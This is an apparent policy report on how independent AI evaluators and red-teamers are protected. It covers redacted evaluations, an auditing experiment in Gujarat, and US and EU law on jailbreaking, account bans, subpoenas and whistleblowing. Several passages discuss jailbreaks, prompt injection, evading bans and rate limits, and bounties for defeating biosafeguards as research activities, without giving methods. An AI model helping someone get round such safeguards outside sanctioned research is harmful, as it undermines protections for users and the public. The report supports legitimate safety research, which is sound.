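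The safety argument is good in this case. METR was worried about AI development accelerating, and a detailed account of how Anthropic had accelerated could help its rivals do the same. But the same argument can justify redacting almost any strong evidence that a model is powerful, since such evidence would interest a competitor, and the company that decides what to redact has a commercial reason to interpret the danger broadly. McCandlish may have been sincere, but readers can't check how often the safety reason alone would have been enough.

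Reuters reported that the companies also feared embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. Greenblatt's dual role had already raised this risk at OpenAI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about intellectual property. Her comparison addresses the objection to showing evaluators secret material, but not to publishing it. Nuclear inspectors usually report sensitive details to a regulator, which can act on them without making them public. If an American regulator could read METR's full findings, Anthropic's redactions would matter much less. At present, readers can judge the findings only from the version that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

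### The White House accord and AB 1405

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

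The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so an auditor whom a company dropped after a critical report would have no claim under it. It gives journalists and politicians a public promise to cite, and it may have encouraged OpenAI to sign its November agreements. But a company could replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one without breaking that promise.

The version of California's AB 1405 before the legislature in 2025 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out the audits it covered, and would create a public way to report auditors' misconduct. These rules could help keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors, but they would not protect an honest auditor if a developer stopped inviting it.

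SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to use any. A developer that dropped METR would not have to take it back, though it would have to describe its outside evaluation accurately in later reports.

European law gives outside evaluators stronger protection, but only when they report a breach of law. The Whistleblower Directive would not require a company to renew its agreement with an evaluator whose conclusions it merely disliked.

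### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from factories in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment in the western state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported that a plant had broken a pollution limit risked losing it as a client.

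The researchers and the regulator ran the experiment on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose roughly half the plants to stay under the existing system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not pick a lenient auditor or withhold payment from a strict one. Independent technicians also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

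Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across the pollutants studied, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, which would reduce that 29% to roughly 6%. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied between plants). The average effect was modest, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

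Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This is strong evidence that their incentives made the difference. The experiment is less informative about which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

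Like Gujarat's plants, AI companies choose who assesses them. Experts told Reuters that this threatened the evaluators' independence. A company could invite an organisation whose methods are unlikely to reveal many problems, or one that has never criticised it. Outsiders would not know who else had asked for access.

Central payment would help less than it did in Gujarat. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its risk assessments, so a company can't withhold its pay. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic also expects its evaluators to be independent, for instance by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. A public fund could pay METR's staff, but it couldn't get them into OpenAI's offices. METR needs companies to grant that access, and it wrote in a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face breach that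 its work depended on "strong working relationships with companies".

The false reports in Gujarat are a poor guide to how often METR would mislead the public. Many auditors there made up favorable numbers to keep a client, but METR has published several criticisms of the companies it depends on. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR its highest level of access five months later.

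Depending on a developer for access could still affect an honest evaluator. She might accept a narrow scope because the alternative is no access, or object only to the redaction that matters most. A reader would have trouble noticing either. METR's record is also only one case, and an evaluator that lost access after its first critical report would leave a much less visible record.

Back-checks might be the most useful part of the experiment to copy. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat a random sample of the first one's work and publish whether the results agreed, without revealing the redacted evidence. Even a small sample would help. If an assessment contained 20 checkable claims and three were misleading, a second team that checked four at random would have about a 51% chance of finding at least one misleading claim. OpenAI now has four assessors but has mostly given them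 different questions, so they are not set up to check one another's findings.

A back-check works best when both teams can measure the same thing. Technicians in Gujarat could return to a chimney and compare their reading with a legal limit. A second evaluator could likewise rerun a benchmark, but couldn't measure how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Two competent teams with identical access might disagree about that without either having been careless or dishonest.

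Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant, and even order it to close, so a truthful audit gave the owner a reason to reduce pollution. The United States has no comparable regulator for advanced AI models, though the FRONTIER Act would create some powers of this kind. More truthful evaluations might still change a company's behaviour by worrying its customers, investors or staff. The experiment doesn't show how strong those pressures would be.

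Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations have the skills to assess a frontier model, and some of them already work for the developers they would assess. A public agency could keep a list of qualified evaluators and choose from it at random, perhaps using enrolment records like those in AB 1405. The agency would also need the power to make a developer admit the chosen evaluator, since a developer that could refuse would still be choosing its own assessor.

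## Researchers and campaign groups with no contract

Most people who test AI systems never ask the developer's permission. An academic or a journalist can open an ordinary account, try to make the model misbehave, and publish the result without letting the company redact it first. But the company can close the account or sue, and whistleblower law seldom protects someone who has only used a public product. Campaign groups that criticise a developer without testing anything can also face lawsuits and demands for their private messages.

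### Terms of service and account bans

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.) The leading companies' terms of service prohibited jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. Companies write these terms to deter criminals, but the terms made no clear exception for someone who jailbreaks a model to warn the public that it can be done.

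Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had published evidence that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on email addresses and credit cards made it hard to open another account.

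Losing the account can matter more to a professional researcher than losing the money, because she may need the same model for all her other projects. She may also have no way to contest the ban. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

Some researchers respond by choosing milder tests, such as testing text instead of more disturbing images, or by sharing their results with only a few friends. Longpre and colleagues learned this from informal conversations with people who had decided to do safety research, so their account leaves out anyone the terms deterred completely. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024) cited an open letter about the legal risks, signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals, as evidence of a chilling effect. The signatures show that the worry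 was common but don't measure how much research people abandoned. No AI developer appears to have sued anyone for testing a public model in good faith, but researchers can't be sure that none will.

People who test a model with downloadable weights can avoid bans by running it on their own computers. This is one reason researchers concentrated on Meta's Llama models. Models that run only on the developer's servers can't be tested this way.

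### Computer misuse after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It covers anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access", and it allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Some courts used to apply it to people who were allowed to use a computer but broke the owner's rules for using it. On that reading, a researcher who broke a chatbot's terms of service might have committed a federal crime.

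The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or folders, and not by using permitted access for a bad purpose.

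The distinction between breaking a company's rules and accessing a system without permission helps people who test chatbots. A researcher with a valid account who asks a model for something forbidden has broken the company's rules, but she had permission to use the system. She would face much greater legal risk if she used the model to reach another customer's conversations.

The Court left open, in a footnote, whether only technical barriers such as passwords can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract can too. A developer could therefore still argue that its terms put certain outputs off limits. It would have a stronger case against someone who kept returning after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

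A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The Supreme Court suggested in *Van Buren* that these should be technological harms, such as corrupted files, which would exclude the harm from an embarrassing news story.

The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that its prosecutors would not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy does not stop companies from suing. It also defines such research as looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Companies have also described ordinary prompting as hacking. Longpre and colleagues recount that OpenAI accused The New York Times of this in 2024, after the newspaper had prompted ChatGPT to produce passages from its articles. OpenAI made the accusation when it tried to have parts of the newspaper's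 copyright lawsuit dismissed.

### The refused copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly with copied films and music in mind. But software is also copyrighted, and companies have used the section against security researchers. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If the court treated 500 jailbreaking prompts as 500 separate acts, a researcher could owe between $100,000 and $1.25 million.

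Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. Security research already had one. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to let them study bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI. NTIA, a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported AI trustworthiness research and, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, favoured an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

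The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered, but thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns", as Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. Her reasoning is sound for account bans, since a copyright exemption won't reopen an artist's account if Midjourney closes it. It is less convincing for lawsuits, because an exemption would have removed one ground for suing.

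The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* called the rationale for the refusal "actually good news". According to Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers*, the decision indicated that researchers do not break section 1201 when they use prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions), open a new account after a ban, or get around limits on the number of requests. But the Copyright Office's interpretation doesn't bind courts, and other techniques may still break the law.

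The table shows how the three kinds of law would probably apply to some common tests.

| What the researcher does | Terms of service | CFAA | DMCA section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks a public model through her own account | Usually a breach | Probably no violation | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually a breach | Uncertain, and riskier after a letter telling her to stay away | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view |
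| Gets around a limit on requests | Usually a breach | Uncertain | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view |
| Breaks into a part of the system closed to users | A breach | A violation | Possibly a violation |

In April 2026, Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reported that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was asking developers which issues to raise in the next round of exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* says the Office has grouped the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. It names only the class on repair, so it doesn't show whether anyone has requested an exemption for AI research again. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. Exemptions the Office renews will run from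 October 2027 to October 2030.

Even if a petition succeeded, the exemption would cover people who circumvent a barrier but not people who distribute tools for doing so. A researcher who published a program that automatically broke a model's safeguards could therefore still face a claim. GitHub received more complaints about circumvention in 2025 than in any earlier year it has reported on, though a few very large takedowns may account for the rise.

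### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises, which together form a safe harbour for good-faith research.

Under the legal promise, a company would agree not to sue anyone who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up any claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid such tests. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so researchers had to rely on the goodwill of the company whose flaws they were reporting.

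The access promise, which Longpre and colleagues call a technical safe harbour, covers account bans. It is harder to keep because a company's automated filters can't easily distinguish a researcher asking for a nerve-agent recipe from a terrorist asking for one. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, give them access through traceable accounts, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could run a transparent appeals process and restore the accounts of people found to be doing legitimate research.

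A company could approve researchers in advance, offer an appeals process, or do both. Advance approval avoids interruptions, but someone like Southen may have no university to vouch for him, and the company could choose a few friendly partners and leave out its critics. An appeals process is open to everyone, but researchers lose access while they wait for a decision.

Neither promise would stop a prosecution. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, such as sexual images of children, whatever the purpose, and a company can't give permission for that. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to provide guidelines and perhaps their own safe harbour. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

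### Promises from companies since 2024

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought it still unclear which activities this covered, and the word "academic" could exclude journalists and campaign groups. Google, Anthropic and Meta also had programmes for outsiders who reported flaws, but the existing safe harbours were mostly limited to traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. A researcher who got a model to produce hate speech would have had no protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

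On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can choose to adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action. CyberScoop reports that they also agree to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work, and that they can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. A researcher therefore has to check for the banner and read the company's own terms before starting.

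HackerOne's framework clearly covers AI research as well as ordinary security testing, which is an improvement on most of the 2024 policies. It protects researchers better against lawsuits than against losing access, because a promise not to sue doesn't prevent an automated filter from closing an account. Companies also don't have to adopt the framework.

Companies also pay outsiders for some safety research. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a reliable way to defeat GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. It makes sense to keep a working method of getting weapons advice secret, but researchers who sign give up the main advantage of being outsiders, which is deciding for themselves what to publish.

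### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Independent researchers were scrutinizing social media companies long before they turned to AI developers. In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University began asking volunteers to install a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the advertisements each volunteer saw on Facebook and sent them to a public database, the Ad Observatory. Facebook's own public archive of political advertisements left some out and didn't show how advertisers had targeted the ones it included.

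Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, and disabled their accounts on 3 August 2021. It said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it. These people included advertisers, whose names appeared on advertisements they had paid Facebook to show to the public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Facebook also cited a privacy order that the Federal Trade Commission had imposed on it. On 5 August, an official at the Commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

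Facebook could ban the researchers without winning any of these arguments, because it owned the accounts. The ban cut them off from Facebook's advertising archive and from CrowdTangle, a tool they used to study misinformation, though it did not remove the extension from volunteers' browsers. It also harmed other researchers who depended on their data. No American law gave any of them a right to have the accounts restored.

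AI companies have even more control than social media companies. Longpre and colleagues note that many people can see a public social media post, while a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person. A project like Ad Observer could ask volunteers to share their chatbot conversations, but these are often much more private than the advertisements people see.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

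In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in federal court in California. CCDH is a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on X. X accused CCDH of breaking its terms by scraping posts (collecting them automatically) and of breaking the CFAA by using someone else's login to see data held by another company. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. It sought tens of millions of dollars, mostly for revenue lost when advertisers left after reading the reports.

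Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He found that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. The advertisers had left because of what the reports said, so X couldn't recover the lost revenue as damages for scraping. The CFAA claim failed because X had not shown a technological loss, a requirement the Supreme Court had suggested in *Van Buren*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief that similarly argued that companies should not use contract claims to collect damages for harm to their reputation.

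If other courts follow Breyer, an AI company that sued a red-teamer for breaking its terms would struggle to recover much, because the breach itself might have cost it a few dollars of computing time. But his ruling doesn't bind other judges, and a company can rewrite its terms, as X did later in 2024 when it added a clause fixing damages at $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a day.

X also appealed. A brief urged the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to a post co-written by Nayar, a legal intern at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. No decision on the appeal appears to be public, so CCDH has been defending itself for over three years.

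### Anti-SLAPP laws

CCDH won early partly because California has an anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is a lawsuit brought mainly to burden a critic with costs. Even a company that expects to lose can make the critic pay lawyers and hand over documents for years before a trial.

California's law lets a critic ask the judge to strike out a claim at the start of the case. The critic must show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, and the company must then show that it will probably win. Evidence-gathering normally stops while the judge decides, and a critic who succeeds can recover her legal fees. These rules reduce a critic's costs and make a hopeless suit more expensive to bring.

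Anti-SLAPP laws have limits, especially in federal court. California's law doesn't apply to federal claims, so CCDH had to defeat the CFAA claim in the ordinary way. Some federal appeals courts refuse to apply state anti-SLAPP laws at all, some states have no such law, and Congress has never passed one. A company with a choice of courts can sue where the critic has less protection. No anti-SLAPP law prevents a company from closing a critic's account or sending a threatening letter.

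The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024, and member states had until May 2026 to write it into national law. Courts must be able to dismiss "manifestly unfounded" claims early, and can order the company that brought them to pay costs and penalties. Courts in the EU must also refuse to enforce an abusive judgment from outside the EU against an EU resident. The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so it would apply if an American developer sued a French critic, but not if a French company sued that critic in Paris over purely French matters.

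### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several non-profits that it was not suing. A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence, and it can be sent to people who are not parties to a case. These subpoenas were part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought over its move away from non-profit control. OpenAI had countersued him.

Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a small policy group that worked on SB 53. According to his account, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, with a demand from OpenAI for, among other things, all his private communications about SB 53. The legislature was still debating the bill. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed it to describe the visit publicly.

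Tyler Johnston's group, The Midas Project, had helped compile "The OpenAI Files". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he received a nearly identical subpoena, which asked for his communications with journalists. Johnston and Calvin both wrote that the demands also covered their contacts with former OpenAI employees. This could affect whistleblowers directly, because a former employee who talks to a campaign group in confidence may not expect their messages to end up with OpenAI's lawyers.

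OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*. In the subpoenas that reporters saw, OpenAI requested donor information and every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether newly active critics had coordinated with him and who had paid for their campaigns. Kwon said using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards.

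These reasons justify some of the questions. If Musk had secretly funded Encode, OpenAI could have argued that the group's brief was part of a rival's campaign. Calvin said that Musk was not involved with Encode and called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. The Midas Project was an even less likely ally of Musk. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that the group had said Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". OpenAI could have asked each group only about its funding and its contacts with Musk. Calvin's messages to legislators about a safety bill had little to do with either.

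Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. One of them, Joshua Achiam, who led the company's mission alignment work, wrote that he was possibly risking his career by doing so.

The groups said that the subpoenas did lasting damage. Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer he approached refused. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, at least one insurer gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as its reason. "It kind of made us uninsurable," Johnston said. A group without insurance has to be more careful about what it publishes, because one lawsuit could close it. The San Francisco Foundation, which had led a petition to California's attorney general about OpenAI, also objected. These are the groups' own accounts, and all of them had reasons to present OpenAI badly, but a refusal of insurance is a more concrete harm than a feeling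 of intimidation.

A judge had allowed OpenAI to collect evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company and his past plans for it. In August 2025 the judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain "through this opening". By then Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI later won at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (22 May 2026). There appears to be no public final ruling on what the groups had to produce. The verdict doesn't answer that question, since OpenAI could be right about Musk and still have asked his supposed allies for too much.

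### Defences against a subpoena

Anti-SLAPP laws let a judge strike out a claim, so they generally can't stop subpoenas like these, which make no claim. OpenAI wasn't asking Encode for money or accusing it of breaking the law.

In a federal case, a company's lawyer can subpoena a group without asking a judge first, but the group can object in writing, usually within 14 days. The company then has to ask the court to enforce its demand. The group can also ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The rules require lawyers to avoid imposing an undue burden, and a judge can order them to pay a financial penalty if they don't.

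The First Amendment can help here. It restrains the government rather than private companies, but a court that orders a group to hand over its messages is part of the government. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court for California refused to make campaigners against same-sex marriage give their opponents internal messages about strategy. It reasoned that disclosure would discourage people from joining such campaigns and speaking freely within them. Encode could make the same argument about its work on SB 53.

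A group needs a lawyer for all of these defences. If the lawyer charged $600 an hour and spent 50 hours on objections and negotiations, the group would pay $30,000 even if it never produced a document. It could recover this money only if a judge decided that OpenAI's lawyers had behaved badly, whereas a critic who wins an anti-SLAPP motion in California normally recovers her legal fees. Legislators could narrow this gap by making a company pay a critic's legal fees whenever a court finds that it subpoenaed far more from the critic than the case needed.

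### The right to data in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some outsiders a right that American researchers lack. Its strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, these services must let qualifying researchers, including some at non-profits, collect publicly available data to study systemic risks in the EU.

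Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data secure. The platform can object that the data would expose trade secrets or create a security weakness, but it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

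On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One of its three findings was that X had obstructed researchers, partly through terms that banned them from scraping public data. X had sued CCDH in California for breaking much the same rule.

Later in the month of the Commission's decision, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, who was already a permanent US resident. A federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

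Article 40 of the Digital Services Act does little for people who study AI models. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold for designation, and the Commission said late that year that it was considering whether to designate it. Even if it did, researchers would get data for studying the service's risks, but not permission to jailbreak the model. The AI Act gives the AI Office access to models but gives independent researchers no similar right.

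### Privacy and security objections

Facebook had reason to fear researchers. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data about Facebook users and their friends, and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected, almost none of whom had taken the quiz. The company had let Kogan collect the data, and its rules had not stopped him from misusing it.

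The European system partly addresses this objection by requiring academics to explain what data they need and how they will protect it, rather than simply trusting them. Ad Observer also differed greatly from Kogan's project, because volunteers chose to share the advertisements they saw and the code was open to inspection. Facebook treated it as a similar threat, though a rule about which personal details a researcher may collect would have protected users just as well.

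AI companies also worry that people will pretend to be researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Letting anyone return after a ban by claiming to do research would make such copying easier. Publishing a jailbreak can also do harm, since it may work on several other models whose developers haven't heard of it.

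Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects people according to what they did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, so someone who copied a model or sold a jailbreak would get no protection. They add that criminals ignore the terms of service, so a strict ban mostly deters people who would have reported flaws.

That reply works well for tests of bias, privacy or bad medical advice, which do little harm even if the person running them turns out to be dishonest. It works less well for tests involving weapons. If a model gives someone posing as a researcher a usable method for making a pathogen, that person will still have it after the account is closed. Requiring approval in advance makes more sense for those tests, provided that someone other than the developer grants it. If a company required approval for every test, it could use the danger of a few to keep out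 the artist who found copied film stills.

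## What protection changed in finance and aviation

Whistleblower laws for AI staff are too new, and the staff too few, for anyone to have measured the laws' effects. Finance and aviation have had similar laws for decades, and economists have used their records to estimate who reports wrongdoing, what they lose by doing so, and how much the law affects whether they report.

### Who reveals corporate fraud

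In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They started from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem.

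In about a third of the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, the company itself revealed the fraud. Employees revealed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators revealed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the SEC only 7%. Dyck and colleagues think employees revealed the most because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while an outside investigator has to search for it. An engineer who reads an AI model's logs every day also comes across evidence this way.

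The 17% is probably too low, because Dyck and colleagues credited a newspaper whenever they found no sign of a source behind its story, and some of those stories may have begun with an employee's tip. The figure also isn't the chance that an employee who sees fraud will report it, because the sample contains only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows how many stayed hidden.

Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% of those in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to financial rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers, and the government pays for much of American healthcare. Two of the whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million each, and another received $70 million.

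The difference remained when the researchers allowed for regulation and the typical number of management layers in an industry. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous shareholder suits than other industries, which is some evidence that rewards don't mainly attract false accusations. But judging by the percentages, the sample had only about 20 healthcare cases, and employees revealed eight or nine of them. Healthcare may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. For example, a billing clerk may be able to prove fraud with a few invoices.

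Among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost significant responsibilities. Many told reporters that they wouldn't do it if they had to choose again.

Auditors who revealed a fraud also suffered for it. Half of them lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Like the auditors in Gujarat, they depended on the companies they checked.

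### Sarbanes-Oxley and the early claimants

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Section 806 forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of the SEC's rules. A company counts as public here if it has shares registered with the SEC or has to file regular reports with it. The employee can report to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor. The burden of proof favours the employee much as it does under the test in *Lawson*, which California's legislature adopted in 2003.

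Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee must first complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. Employees rarely won in the law's first three years, although its supporters had high hopes and one called it "the promised land". Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, read all of the department's decisions from that period, more than 700. OSHA resolved 361 complaints and found for the employee in 13 (3.6%). Employees won 6 of 93 appeals to the department's judges (6.5%).

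Most of the others lost before anyone ruled on why the company had punished them. The law gave employees 90 days to complain, and a third of those who lost in front of a judge had missed that deadline. Judges also rejected claims from people who worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and from people who had reported fraud in general but not fraud against shareholders.

When OSHA did consider whether the report had contributed to the punishment, employees won 10.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before the judges, who applied the same test. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying the test, partly because it lacked money for proper investigations. The judges' figure comes from only around ten cases, but a difference that large suggests that a burden of proof favorable to employees does little to protect them if the agency applying it doesn't understand it or can't afford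 to investigate.

Employees' win rate did not improve over time. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2011), OSHA upheld 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211 between 2002 and May 2011. If 13 of the 21 came in the first three years, employees won only about eight in the next six years.

These rates can't show how many of the employees who lost deserved to win. Some early complaints were surely weak, and companies had good reason to settle the strong ones. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, gives OSHA's results for 2018 to 2023 under the more than 20 whistleblower laws OSHA enforces. OSHA found that the employer had probably retaliated in 203 cases, while employees settled 4,570, so most people who got anything got it by agreement. The report doesn't give the amounts, and a settlement can range from a fair payment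 to a neutral job reference.

In 2010 Congress doubled the deadline for filing Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims to 180 days, extended the law to subsidiaries, and stopped employers from forcing these claims into private arbitration. The evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that the 90-day deadline in the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act could block many valid claims.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley has to prove that reporting misconduct contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to make his reports more favourable, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had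 not been required to find that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

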